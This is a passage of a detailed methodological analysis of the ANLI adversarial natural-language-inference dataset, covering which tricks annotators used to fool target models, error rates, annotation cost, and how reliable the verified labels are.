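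Most of that fall is more simply explained by the new genres added in A3, some of which, such as children's stories, give annotators few dates to write about. A1 and A2 both took their premises from Wikipedia, and the numerical share fell by only 2.3 points between them, about the difference one would expect by chance between two samples of 1,000. The large drop came in A3. Across the development sets, 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples are numerical, compared with 17.2% of the news examples, 10.5% of those from how-to instructions and 3.5% of those from fiction.

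The Wikipedia part of A3 allows a fairer comparison with A1 and A2. Across the three rounds, 39.7% of the 2,200 Wikipedia examples, or about 873, were numerical. A1 contributed 408 of these and A2 contributed 385, which leaves about 80 of the 200 Wikipedia examples in A3. The numerical share on Wikipedia premises therefore stayed about the same, at 41% in A1, 39% in A2 and 40% in A3.

Nie and colleagues found numbers in 30% of the A1 hypotheses, 27% of the A2 hypotheses and 15% of the A3 hypotheses. The share of premises with numbers was also lower in A3, at 42%, compared with 72% in A1 and 73% in A2.

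The target models seem to have learned something about numbers. Williams and colleagues took a third-round model trained on the A2 training set and tested it on the A2 development set. It gave the correct label an average probability of 0.50 on numerical examples and between 0.41 and 0.45 on the other four main types. Writers still found numerical examples that fooled the third-round models. The writers may have moved on to harder numerical examples, but the tags are too coarse to show this.

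Rearranging the sentence, as in turning "Bill bit John" into "John bit Bill", is a better candidate for a trick that writers dropped. Such changes decided the label in 14.5% of A1 examples and 8.0% of A2 examples, a fall too large to be chance. Meanwhile, negation rose from 5.6% to 9.8% and wordplay from 2.0% to 5.7%. The premises came from the same source in both rounds, so something else about the second round changed what fooled the model. It could be the training on A1, but RoBERTa had also replaced BERT, and writers had ten tries instead of five.

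The basic type as a whole rose by almost ten points between A1 and A2. Its further rise in A3 appears to come from the new genres, since the same subtraction as before gives about 42% for the Wikipedia part of A3, almost the same as in A2.

### Which tricks work best per attempt?

The tags cannot answer this question because the development sets contain only successes. For any trick *t*, the chance that an attempt using it succeeds is

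P(success | t) = P(t | success) × P(success) / P(t).

The tags provide an estimate of the first term on the right, the share of successes that use the trick, although the researchers' balancing of the labels distorts it somewhat. The overall success rate, P(success), is also known, but P(t), the share of all attempts that use the trick, is not. If 40% of successes involve numbers, then attempts with numbers succeed at the average rate if writers used numbers in 40% of all attempts, and at twice the average rate if they used them in only 20%.

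Most attempts that failed to fool the model went into ANLI's training sets, which Williams and colleagues did not tag. A researcher could tag a few hundred of these failures from each round to get a rough idea of which tricks had a high success rate and which were merely popular.

In a 2022 competition to fool a question-answering model, a team from the University of Texas at Austin planned its attacks with a systematic approach based on linguistics. The team finished first, and the approach as a whole produced a model error rate of 62% (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022, *longhorns at DADC 2022*). This figure can't be compared with ANLI's error rates because the task was different, but it suggests that knowing what to try helps annotators fool a model.

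### What the hypotheses look like

On the surface, ANLI's hypotheses are rather ordinary. They average 10.3 words, compared with 10.4 in MultiNLI and 7.5 in SNLI. The premises are where the length differs, at 55.6 words on average in ANLI against 19.5 and 14.0. Nie and colleagues also counted how many hypotheses contain certain kinds of words, whether or not the label depends on them:

| Hypotheses with | SNLI | MultiNLI | A1 | A2 | A3 |
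|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4% | 8–9% | 30% | 27% | 15% |
| Words about time | 4% | 7–9% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Negation | 1% | 16% | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Pronouns | 7% | 20–24% | 9% | 7% | 13% |
| Quantifiers ("many", "every") | 3% | 16–17% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| More than 20 words | under 1% | 2–3% | 5% | 4% | 4% |

Apart from numbers and time, nothing here is unusual for a hypothesis in MultiNLI. Writers mostly fool the model without long or elaborate sentences. The difficulty must come from how the hypothesis relates to the premise, and a 55-word premise has many more details to connect or confuse than a caption does.

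Hypothesis length is a familiar clue to the label, but the pattern in ANLI reverses the one in SNLI. In SNLI, neutral hypotheses are the longest, averaging 8.3 words, against 7.4 for contradictions and 6.8 for entailments. In ANLI's development sets, neutral hypotheses are the shortest, averaging 9.4 words, and contradictions are the longest, at 11.4. If the target models had learned from SNLI and MultiNLI that long hypotheses tend to be neutral, short neutral hypotheses and long contradictions would be more likely to fool them. A future model could learn the reversed pattern instead, but it would be a weak clue because lengths vary a great deal within each label.

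The vocabulary also suggests that writers often looked for a word in the premise and used its opposite. Words such as "one", "first", "new" and "best" are frequent in the premises, while "two", "last", "old" and "least" are frequent in the hypotheses. Williams and colleagues warn that such habits may leave clues of their own. They also conclude that the hypotheses have a more varied vocabulary than the premises, because the most common words recur less often in them. That comparison is unconvincing because the premises are more than five times as long. A later experiment with twenty rounds of collection measured variety more directly.

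### Which types did later models find hardest?

Williams and colleagues also tested five models from 2019 or 2020 that had not served as targets. Each had been trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all three ANLI training sets. The table shows the average probability each model gave the correct label. Guessing would score about 0.33.

| Model | Numerical | Basic | Reference | Tricky | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
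| RoBERTa-Large | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| BART-Large | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| XLNet-Large | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

By these averages, tricky examples are clearly the hardest type only for ALBERT, though Williams and colleagues call them the hardest for all the models. For the other four, the basic or reference type is as hard or slightly harder. The only result that holds for all five models is that numerical examples were the easiest. The study's summary table assigns some of these averages to different types than its detailed tables do. The figures above come from the detailed tables, which agree with the scores for the more specific tags. In the preprint, which used different and mostly smaller models, reference was the hardest type.

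The specific tags show larger differences. Examples about dates scored between 0.62 and 0.67, while those about counting, which are much rarer, scored between 0.50 and 0.59. Examples that depend on what a speaker implied, such as Greg's "some", scored between 0.46 and 0.51, as did most of those about exhaustive lists. Both kinds are also uncommon, so the models may have seen too few of them in training. Rarity doesn't explain the low scores on examples that require outside facts, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.56, because these make up about a quarter of the examples. However, the two experts agreed least on this tag.

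A model can also be more or less sure of its mistakes. Williams and colleagues measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where the sum runs over the three labels. It is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one label and about 1.58 when it gives all three the same. BART, XLNet and ELECTRA each chose the correct label for 58% of the development examples. Entropy was around 0.12 for the first two on most types and around 0.4 for ELECTRA. BART and XLNet were thus wrong just as often but considerably more confident.

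ALBERT, the most accurate of the five models, did best on Wikipedia examples, where it gave the correct label an average probability of 0.64. The average was 0.60 on how-to instructions, 0.58 on news, 0.57 on fiction, 0.55 on legal text and 0.52 on passages from the RTE competition. The Wikipedia average is inflated because it includes all of A1, the easiest round for these models. On reference examples, ALBERT averaged 0.71 for how-to instructions and 0.50 for fiction. This gap could be because stories have more characters for a pronoun to refer to, but the 0.71 is based on only about 29 examples.

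Stronger models have appeared since, but Madaan and colleagues' 2024 results on A3 are overall scores, so we can't tell from them whether the same types are still hard.

### What the writers' explanations can show

The writers' explanations of their successes average 21 words. Explanations for neutral examples are the longest, at about 24 words, perhaps because the writer has to rule out the other two labels.

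The Mechanical Turk task was called "Beat the System", and many writers adopted the word "system", which appears 753 times in the 3,200 explanations. "Confused", "think" and "know" are also common. Williams and colleagues suggest that the writers either thought of the model as having a mind or used such words metaphorically. Words like "probably", "may" and "could" are common too, so at least some writers knew they were guessing.

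Annotators' guesses about why the model failed are sometimes specific. In one news story, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. An annotator wrote the hypothesis that the crowd "believed they knew the name of the goose". The model predicted neutral, and the annotator thought the word "believe" might have made the statement seem ambiguous to it. This is reasonable, but testing it would require changing the word and running the model again, preferably on many such sentences. Counting how often annotators blame a certain word would only show what they expect to confuse a model.

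The explanations are more useful as evidence about the label. The one for *Toolbox Murders* gives the year as 2019, and without that date a later reader would think the label was a mistake. Others reveal an assumption that the reader may not share. One premise describes a former naval base in Port Melbourne, HMAS *Lonsdale*, that originally had another name. The hypothesis is that the base was in Perth before it was renamed, and both verifiers agreed with the writer that this is a contradiction. The writer explained that "a naval base cannot be moved". The premise doesn't rule out an earlier site, so the label depends on that assumption.

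## How often does an attempt succeed, and what does it cost?

Most of the hypotheses that people wrote for ANLI did not fool the target model. Nie and colleagues report two error rates for each round, one from before the verifiers checked the labels and one from after:

unverified model error rate = (hypotheses where the prediction differs from the target label) / (all hypotheses)

verified model error rate = (those of them whose label the verifiers confirmed) / (all hypotheses)

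Both rates have the same denominator, which includes the failed attempts. The third, fourth and sixth rows of the table are calculated from the two rates by division, and the other rows are published figures.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A3, Wikipedia only | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified error rate | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% | 18.54% |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% | 9.52% |
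| Apparent successes that verifiers confirmed | 62% | 49% | 49% | 47% | 51% |
| Hypotheses per fooling example | 5.5 | 12.4 | 11.6 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Mean tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| 1 / unverified error rate | 3.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Median tries | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean seconds per verified example | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 | 283 |
| Median seconds per verified example | 125 | 189 | 157 | 190 | 156 |

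Overall, fewer than one hypothesis in ten became a fooling example. In the rounds after the first, when the model got a hypothesis wrong, the verifiers agreed with the intended label about half the time.

The confirmed share of apparent successes fell because confirmed model errors declined faster than unconfirmed cases. Out of every 100 hypotheses, confirmed errors dropped from 18.3 in A1 to 8.1 in A2, while unconfirmed cases dropped only from 11.4 to 8.5. Writers' mistakes don't become rarer just because the model improves. Some of the unconfirmed hypotheses may also have had the right label, since verifiers make mistakes too.

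### Tries and time

The mean number of tries is almost the same measurement as the unverified error rate. If a share *u* of *N* hypotheses fool the model, there are *uN* apparent successes, and the number of hypotheses per success is

N / (uN) = 1/u.

For A1 this gives 3.4, the published mean, and for the later rounds slightly less than the published 6.4. The rise in tries mostly repeats the information in the error rate, though Nie and colleagues treat it as a further sign that the rounds became harder.

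It isn't entirely clear what counted as a try. The text describes a writer making attempts on one premise until the model errs or the writer reaches the limit, but the table reports tries per verified example. The numbers make it unlikely that tries were counted within a single job. In A2 the median was 4 and the limit was 10, so the upper half of the counts would have to average at least 8.8 for the mean to reach 6.4. More likely, the count continued through abandoned jobs until the writer's next success.

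Half of all verified examples took less than about two and a half minutes, but some took far longer, so the mean is nearly five minutes. The time per verified example rose only from A1 to A2, although Nie and colleagues report that it rose with later rounds. From A2 to A3 the mean fell by over a minute. Even on Wikipedia premises it fell slightly, while the median stayed at about 189 seconds.

A verified error rate of 9.52% on ANLI's 169,265 examples means about 16,100 fooling examples. At an average of 283 seconds each, they took roughly 1,270 hours to write, or more than seven months of 40-hour weeks for one person. This assumes that the 283 seconds cover all the work behind a verified example, including abandoned jobs and hypotheses that the verifiers rejected. If the time is per apparent success, as the tries seem to be, the total is nearly 2,500 hours. The higher figure seems more likely,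 because the lower one leaves only about 27 seconds per attempt, rather than 50, to think up and type a sentence about a 55-word passage.

The number of fooling examples is uncertain too. Potts's comparison of labels and predictions implies that about 21,000 pairs in the released data have a final label that differs from the model's prediction. In some of these, the verifiers overruled the writer in favour of a third label, but it is hard to tell whether that explains the whole difference.

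Neither estimate includes the verifiers' work. About 31,400 hypotheses seemed to fool the model, and each needed two or three judgements, for a total of roughly 63,000 to 94,000. That is four to six judgements for every confirmed fooling example, because verifiers also had to check the half that failed verification.

### The price of an example

Kiela and colleagues asked the creators of three datasets what it had cost to write and validate an example. The answers were about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and close to $1.00 for ANLI.

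The first two prices refer to the small part of each corpus that other workers relabelled. The ANLI price is harder to interpret because most ANLI examples are failed attempts that nobody checked. If the $1 is an average over all 169,265 examples, each fooling example cost about $10.50. If it is the price of one fooling example, it covered at least 283 seconds of writing and the verifiers' judgements, so the writer earned less than $12.70 an hour. The comparison with validated examples suggests the second reading, but the cost of a fooling example is still uncertain by a factor of ten.

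Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to rise in later rounds as models became harder to fool. ANLI supports this, since writers in A2 had to produce more than twice as many hypotheses per fooling example as writers in A1, and were paid at a higher rate. Kiela and colleagues also argued that the extra cost could still be worthwhile if adversarial datasets last longer as tests. In a 2020 talk about ANLI, Nie and colleagues listed the trade-off in cost and time between adversarial and ordinary collection as an underexplored question. A later experiment with twenty rounds measured relative cost more directly.

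### What does the error rate measure?

Nie and colleagues treat a lower error rate as a sign of a better model, provided that annotator quality and premise difficulty stay constant. Neither condition clearly held in ANLI. The error rate depends on the model, the annotators, the premises, the pay and the rules of the task.

The limit on tries is one such rule, and it doubled after the first round. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a higher limit would leave the error rate unchanged. But some jobs are harder than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that in half of the jobs each attempt has a 50% chance of fooling the model, and in the other half a 5% chance. With a limit of 5 tries, 18.5% of all attempts succeed. With a limit of 10, only 14.0% do, although the model and the writers are the same. The additional attempts come almost entirely from the hard jobs, which the lower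 limit would have cut short. (Writers who learn from the feedback as they go would offset some of this.)

In their talk, Nie and colleagues said that the error rate had halved over three rounds, from 29.68% in A1 to 14.79% on the Wikipedia part of A3. This is the most impressive comparison but also the least reliable, because nearly all of the drop came between A1 and A2, when much else changed besides the training data. Training on adversarial examples may have contributed, but it's impossible to tell how much from these figures.

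The fairer comparison, between A2 and the Wikipedia part of A3, shows a much smaller change. The unverified rate fell from 16.59% to 14.79%, and the verified rate fell by about a seventh, from 8.07% to 6.92%. The drop in the verified rate would be too large for chance if all the attempts were independent, but many come from the same writer or concern the same premise. Higher pay and more practice probably made the writers somewhat better by the third round, in which case the model improved by more than the drop in these rates. Still, a round of new training data seems to have produced a fairly small gain in resistance to the next attacks.

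The source of the premises made a bigger difference than that. In A3, the verified error rate was 6.9% for Wikipedia and about 9.0% for news, fiction, how-to instructions and the other new sources, calculated by removing the Wikipedia examples from the totals. The target models and the rules were the same for both. If the researchers had used only the new sources in the third round, the error rate would have risen between A2 and A3, and readers could have wrongly concluded that the model had become worse.

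Kiela and colleagues report a verified error rate of 33.24% for NLI on their Dynabench platform, in a table that covers four rounds and 170,294 examples. The rate seems to describe only the fourth round, which added about 1,000 examples. An average over all four rounds would be only about 10% even if every one of those new examples had fooled the model. If so, there were some 340 confirmed errors in the fourth round, and people fooled the new target models about four times as often as in A3. Those models were presumably no weaker, so the writers, the premises or the more informative interface must have made the difference. Kiela and colleagues did expect expert linguists to have a much higher success rate than crowdworkers.

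### Three annotators who timed themselves

ANLI's published averages don't show how much individual writers differed. A small study of reading comprehension gives some idea, because the people who wrote the questions also analysed their own records. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe how they wrote 100 questions for the competition that the University of Texas team won. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. Each question had to have an answer that appeared word for word in a short passage, and the target model did not change.

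The platform counted 45 of the 100 questions as successes. The annotators thought it had missed 10 others, where the model was wrong but its answer shared enough words with the correct one to count as right. One question was what Eric Fellner was working on. The correct answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the model gave only the title of the original film and was marked correct. NLI avoids this problem because the model picks one of three labels, and only the correct label counts as right. For tasks with longer answers, the error rate also depends on the scoring rule.

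A success rate of 45% is far above ANLI's, but an annotator working alone needed 1,537 seconds per success, or almost 26 minutes, more than five times ANLI's mean. A high success rate may just mean that people think for a long time before they submit. The annotators could also skip any passage that looked unpromising, and they did not count how many they skipped, while ANLI's writers received both a premise and a target label.

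Working together did not reduce the labor needed per success. Pairs needed 2,778 seconds of combined working time per success, and groups of three needed 4,424. Dividing by the number of people gives 23 and 25 minutes of elapsed time, so groups were hardly faster than one person. Romero Diaz and colleagues found that group members often disagreed about which questions would fool the model. They still recommend working in pairs because it made the task less tedious.

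Practice seems to have helped. In sessions with a single annotator, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from 0 to 0.44, 0.50 and finally 0.61. These figures come from only 43 questions, and the passages varied, but the rise would be expected if people were learning a fixed model's weaknesses. The rate for pairs, whose members changed from session to session, stayed close to 0.6 throughout.

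Success also varied by topic. The annotators fooled the model with 5 of 7 questions about literature and all 4 about science, but only 8 of 23 about sports and 6 of 16 about history. They thought narrative passages and familiar subjects were easier to work with than passages full of names and dates. The Texas team's 62% in the same competition suggests that the error rate also depends a good deal on who writes the questions, though the comparison with 45% is loose because the samples were small and the checking differed.

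### Writing against large language models

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent count of attempts against large language models, though for exam questions rather than NLI. Subject experts wrote difficult academic questions, and the project rejected any that leading models could answer. The experts made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 of the questions. That is 18.6%, almost exactly ANLI's unverified rate, but the match is a coincidence, since specialists wrote these questions and several models had to fail each one.

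After further review, 2,500 questions entered the final set, or about one for every 28 attempts. Reviewers also rejected questions for reasons other than a wrong reference answer, so this ratio isn't a verified error rate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of the physics questions that had passed review and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Some of the models' apparent failures on these questions may therefore have been the writers' mistakes, as in ANLI before verification.

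An example from mathematics shows how much work a single success can take. In the spring of 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, each of which at most three of five language models could answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports that many contributors revised their questions after reading the models' replies, but it doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. Thirty-five of the contributors wrote most of the questions at a three-day workshop, which works out to roughly one person's working day per question, including talks and discussion. Nobody was paid for the questions.

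A successful attempt is also harder to define against a language model, which may answer the same question wrongly on one run and correctly on the next. A classifier such as BERT always gives the same prediction for the same pair, so a hypothesis either fools it or doesn't. Stump and colleagues had GPT-5.5 attempt each of 100 questions 20 times. It solved 75 at least once, but only 27 every time. An annotator who sees a single wrong answer therefore learns less than an ANLI writer did, and an error rate from single runs will count as failures many questions that the model can sometimes solve.

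The best model's score in a single run rose from 44 in May to 91 in September. Unlike the May models, the September models could search the web and run code, and the questions had been public since June. Even so, the best models came close to the maximum score within five months on a test that took about a day of expert work per question.

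## Are the labels of the successful examples correct?

In one example from ANLI's second round, the premise is about Albert Levitt, a judge and law professor who died on 18 June 1968. The hypothesis mentions in passing that he died in the summer of 1978. The label is neutral, but the target model predicted contradiction. The model was right, because the two dates conflict. At least two verifiers nevertheless agreed with the writer's label, so the pair is in the development set, where a model that correctly predicts contradiction is marked wrong. Williams and colleagues list it among the label errors they found.

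### How many apparent successes are mislabelled?

The share of apparent successes that are really writers' mistakes depends on three rates. Let *w* be the share of hypotheses that writers mislabel, *d* the chance that the model disagrees with a wrong label, and *m* the model's error rate on correctly labelled pairs. Out of all hypotheses, a share *w·d* have the wrong label and seem to fool the model, while a share (1 − *w*)·*m* have the right label and really do fool it. The mislabelled share of the apparent successes is therefore

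w·d / (w·d + (1 − w)·m).

The table gives results for invented but plausible values, with *w* = 0.08 and *d* = 0.8. The value of *d* is below 1 because a confusing sentence can mislead the writer and the model in the same way. The last column applies ANLI's rule that two verifiers must choose the writer's label, assuming that each verifier independently chooses a right label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

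| Model's error rate *m* | Mislabelled before verification | Mislabelled after verification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 7% |
| 0.02 | 78% | 29% |

When the model errs on 2% of pairs, nearly four in five apparent successes are mistakes by the writer. Verification has to become stricter as models improve, because the same verifiers who leave 3% of the accepted labels wrong in the first row leave 29% wrong in the last. Even 29% is optimistic, because it assumes that verifiers err independently, and a sentence that misleads one verifier will often mislead the next.

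An 8% mislabelling rate is plausible for ANLI. If every label the verifiers did not confirm was wrong and *d* was 0.8, writers mislabelled 14% of their hypotheses in A1 and 11% in A2 and A3. The true rates must be lower, because verifiers also reject some correct labels.

### How much did ANLI's verifiers agree?

Nie and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 in A1, 0.69 in A2 and 0.68 in A3, compared with 0.70 for SNLI and 0.68 for FEVER. Verifiers chose the writer's label 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% of the time in the three rounds, compared with 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MultiNLI. By these figures, ANLI's labels look about as reliable as those of ordinary datasets.

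The comparison flatters ANLI. The kappas cover only the development and test sets, and every example in those sets had already passed verification. A little algebra shows what they measure. Kappa compares three labels per example, from the writer and the first two verifiers. Let *b* be the share of examples on which both verifiers chose the writer's label. On the rest, exactly one of them did, and a third verifier broke the tie. Three labels form three pairs. All three pairs match in the first case and one matches in the second, so the observed agreement is

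P = b + (1 − b)/3.

With three equally common labels, chance agreement is 1/3, and kappa is

κ = (P − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = b.

A kappa of 0.72 therefore means that 72% of these examples passed at the first stage and 28% needed a tie-breaker. By the same reasoning, the verifiers' agreement with the writer should be (1 + *b*)/2, which matches the published percentages for all three rounds. The kappas and the percentages appear to be the same measurement, taken on examples that had already passed the filter.

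The SNLI and MultiNLI percentages, by contrast, include pairs whose label the other workers rejected. Across all the apparent successes in A2, of which verifiers confirmed only 49%, agreement with the writer must have been between 41% and 67%. But comparing that range with the SNLI and MultiNLI percentages is unfair to the A2 writers, because pairs on which the model and the writer disagree will contain many writers' mistakes even if the writers are as careful as SNLI's were. A fair comparison requires verifying every hypothesis, including those that did not fool the model.

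In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had separate groups of workers write 11,000 hypotheses each with no model, with a static target model, and with a dynamic one. Other workers then labelled every hypothesis as entailed or not entailed, without seeing the original label. The researchers kept a hypothesis if the first three labellers agreed, or if four out of five agreed after two more were added. This left 69.9% of the hypotheses written with no model, 64.6% of those written with the static model and 62.8% of those written with the dynamic one.

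Trying to fool a model thus lowered agreement by five to seven points, a much smaller loss than the 30% of hypotheses that failed verification without any model. Careless verifiers can't explain most of that 30%. Wallace and colleagues took a set of test examples written by experts and removed the 2% or so that workers most often got wrong. On the rest, a single worker chose the right label 93.2% of the time. If verifiers were that accurate and erred independently, about 96% of clear, correctly labelled hypotheses would pass. The other failures probably occurred because the hypotheses were wrongly labelled, badly written or open to dispute.

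### What did experts make of the labels?

The linguist who tagged ANLI's 3,200 development examples disagreed with 2.6% of the labels (3.3% in A1, 2.5% in A2 and 2.2% in A3). The linguist also judged 5.0% of the examples ambiguous, meaning that more than one label seemed appropriate. (Williams and colleagues gave about 3% for both figures in the text of their 2020 preprint, but the detailed table in the published version has the 5.0%.) In one ambiguous pair, the premise calls *Diablo* the first Western starring Scott Eastwood, and the hypothesis calls it the last. The label is contradiction, but the model's prediction of neutral is reasonable because an actor's first Western can also be his last.

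These percentages depend heavily on who judges the examples. Two experts tagged the same 300 examples. The first found 8 label errors and the second found 17, and their agreement rate implies that they had only about 3 in common. The first marked 16 examples as ambiguous and the second marked 8, again with about 3 in common. At least one expert rejected the label in about 22 examples (7%), but both did so in only about 3 (1%).

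The true error rate is plausibly between 2% and 7%. The first expert's 2.6% is more likely too low than too high, because the expert knew each label before judging it, and a reader who knows the label can often find an interpretation that fits.

Ambiguity rose each round, from 2.8% in A1 to 4.0% in A2 and 7.6% in A3. The selection problem would produce such a rise, since a stronger model makes fewer clear mistakes for writers to find. But the increase from A1 to A2 is small enough to be chance, and A3 introduced new genres and more hypotheses that depend on opinion.

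Label errors at this rate hardly matter for a model that scores 70%, the highest score Madaan and colleagues found on A3 in 2024, but they could account for half of the mistakes counted against a model that scores 95%.

### Labels that depend on the reader

Whether some labels are correct depends on what the reader assumes. One premise describes *Henry V* as a 2012 British television film, and the hypothesis is that it is seven years old this year. Williams and colleagues note that the label could be contradiction or neutral, depending on the current year, the month of the first broadcast and the date of writing. A reader in 2019 could also defend entailment. In 2026 the film is fourteen, so a reader who uses today's date has to choose contradiction, while one who uses only the premise has to choose neutral in any year. Verifiers are unlikely to notice the problem if they read the pair soon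 after it was written. Both verifiers confirmed the label about the ages of the two *Toolbox Murders* films, which is now out of date.

Other labels depend on whether the reader interprets the premise by strict logic or as ordinary conversation. In one premise, Bernardo Provenzano "was suspected of having been the head" of a Mafia faction, the Corleonesi. The hypothesis is that nobody ever confirmed he was its leader. The writer and both verifiers chose entailment, and the model predicted neutral. In conversation, "suspected" implies "not proved", because a speaker who knew of proof would have mentioned it. The model's answer is correct under strict logic, because a suspicion can later be confirmed and the premise doesn't rule that out.

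The same conflict arises over Greg, who is described as giving "some" of the information when he had given all of it, and there too the verifiers were unanimous. ANLI's instructions don't resolve it. "Definitely correct" sounds like a request for strict logic, but people still seem to interpret sentences as they would in conversation. Unanimous verifiers are excellent evidence for a label if the dataset is supposed to record what ordinary readers infer, but they can all be wrong if it is supposed to record what follows logically.

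Readers also differ on how much outside knowledge to use. One how-to text explains which poles are suitable for limbo, and the hypothesis is that limbo is a type of dance. The confirmed label is neutral, but the expert disagreed, presumably because it is common knowledge that limbo is a dance. In the motorcyclist example, however, common knowledge about lampposts was enough for entailment, so a model can't learn a consistent rule from the two labels.

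Disputes like these go back to the first textual entailment competition. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) reports that when researchers relabelled the competition's data, many of the new labels differed from the old ones. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the causes into ten categories. Some concern uncertainty about what a sentence means, and others annotators' biases or the design of the task.

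### What does filtering by agreement remove?

Suppose that a share *q* of all potential verifiers would choose the writer's label for a given pair. With a third verifier to break ties, as in ANLI, the pair passes with probability

q² + 2q²(1 − q) = q²(3 − 2q).

Under the stricter rule that Wallace and colleagues used, the writer's label survives with probability q³ + 3q⁴(1 − q).

| Share who would choose the writer's label | Passes ANLI's rule | Passes the stricter rule |
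|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 98% |
| 80% | 90% | 76% |
| 60% | 65% | 37% |
| 40% | 35% | 11% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% |

Both rules are meant to remove labels that few people share, and they remove most of them. They also remove many pairs on which people are divided. ANLI's rule discards or relabels a third of the pairs where 60% of people agree with the writer's label, and it confirms a third of those where only 40% agree. In these confirmed pairs, the model may be counted as wrong even though it chose the more popular label. The stricter rule confirms far fewer such pairs, but it loses nearly two thirds of the pairs with a 60% majority.

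Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, explain why the search for errors attracts ambiguous pairs in the first place. Let *p* be the distribution of labels that people give to a pair, and *r* the probabilities that the model gives. The model's expected loss, a standard measure of how badly it predicts people's labels, has two parts:

−Σ p(l) log r(l) = H(p) + D(p‖r).

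H(p) is the entropy of the human labels, which is high when people disagree. D(p‖r), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. If a model reproduces human judgement perfectly, the divergence is zero, and writers can increase the loss only by finding pairs that people disagree about. This is true even if the writers make no mistakes.

Ideally, writers would be rewarded only for the gap between the model's predictions and human judgments, not for disagreement among people. Requiring verifiers to agree is a rough way to avoid rewarding disagreement, and it could exclude useful examples. If people split evenly on a pair's label while the model is 99% sure of one answer, the model has a real fault, but the filter may well discard the pair.

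### Does adversarial training data make models overconfident?

Li and Michael tested whether these two biases, towards ambiguous pairs in the search and against them in the filter, affect trained models. They trained RoBERTa-Large on SNLI and MultiNLI, on ANLI alone, and on all three. To compare the models' probabilities with the actual split of human opinion, they used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each of 1,514 examples from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI.

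They found no clear difference in accuracy at any level of ambiguity, whether they scored the models against a randomly chosen person or against the most popular label. But the model trained only on ANLI was nearly certain of its answer much more often than the other two. Its probabilities were also further from the distribution of human labels, and the gap grew faster as people disagreed more. When it was more than 80% confident, its confidence was a worse guide to its accuracy on SNLI, and the result on MultiNLI was borderline. Adding the ordinary data to the training mixture removed the problem, and Nie and colleagues had used such a mixture from the start.

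Li and Michael suspect that the agreement filter caused the overconfidence by keeping ambiguous examples out of the training data. But about nine in ten of ANLI's training examples are failed attempts that no verifier saw, so the filter could have affected only a small part of that data.

Li and Michael also offer other explanations. One is that SNLI and MultiNLI were unfamiliar kinds of text for the model trained only on ANLI, but they argue that unfamiliar text should have lowered accuracy as well. Another is that this model's training set was about a sixth the size of the ordinary one, which they could have tested by cutting an ordinary training set down to ANLI's size. Writers may also have preferred clear-cut cases that were sure to earn the bonus.

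### Telling errors from disagreement

ChaosNLI does not include ANLI, so the best evidence about how people disagree over NLI labels comes from ordinary datasets. Madaan and colleagues used ChaosNLI to examine the supposed errors of Llama 3.1 405B on MultiNLI. In one case, which depended on an unstated attitude towards Cuba, 31 of the 100 annotators chose the same label as the model. In another, the model chose the most popular human label, and MultiNLI's official label was the unpopular one. In the reverse case, the model was marked correct for a label that most people rejected.

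The same selection problem appears in other tasks where a strong model is tested against imperfect labels. *Stands to Reason* (2025) studies whether models can recognise idioms. Annotators reviewed the models' supposed errors and found that many of the labels were wrong or ambiguous, especially where the larger models had been marked wrong. The study stresses that this doesn't make the datasets bad, because an accurate model disagrees with few labels, and those will naturally include the few doubtful labels.

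However, strong models still make many real mistakes. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 cases in which GPT-4o or o3-mini disagreed with the human label. Most were the models' errors, though many were the annotators'. The study also warns against raising the models' scores to compensate for the annotators' errors, since nobody had checked the labels that the models agreed with. ANLI also leaves such labels unchecked. With the invented values used above, writers and the model would share a wrong label on 1.6% of all hypotheses, and those pairs would enter the training set.

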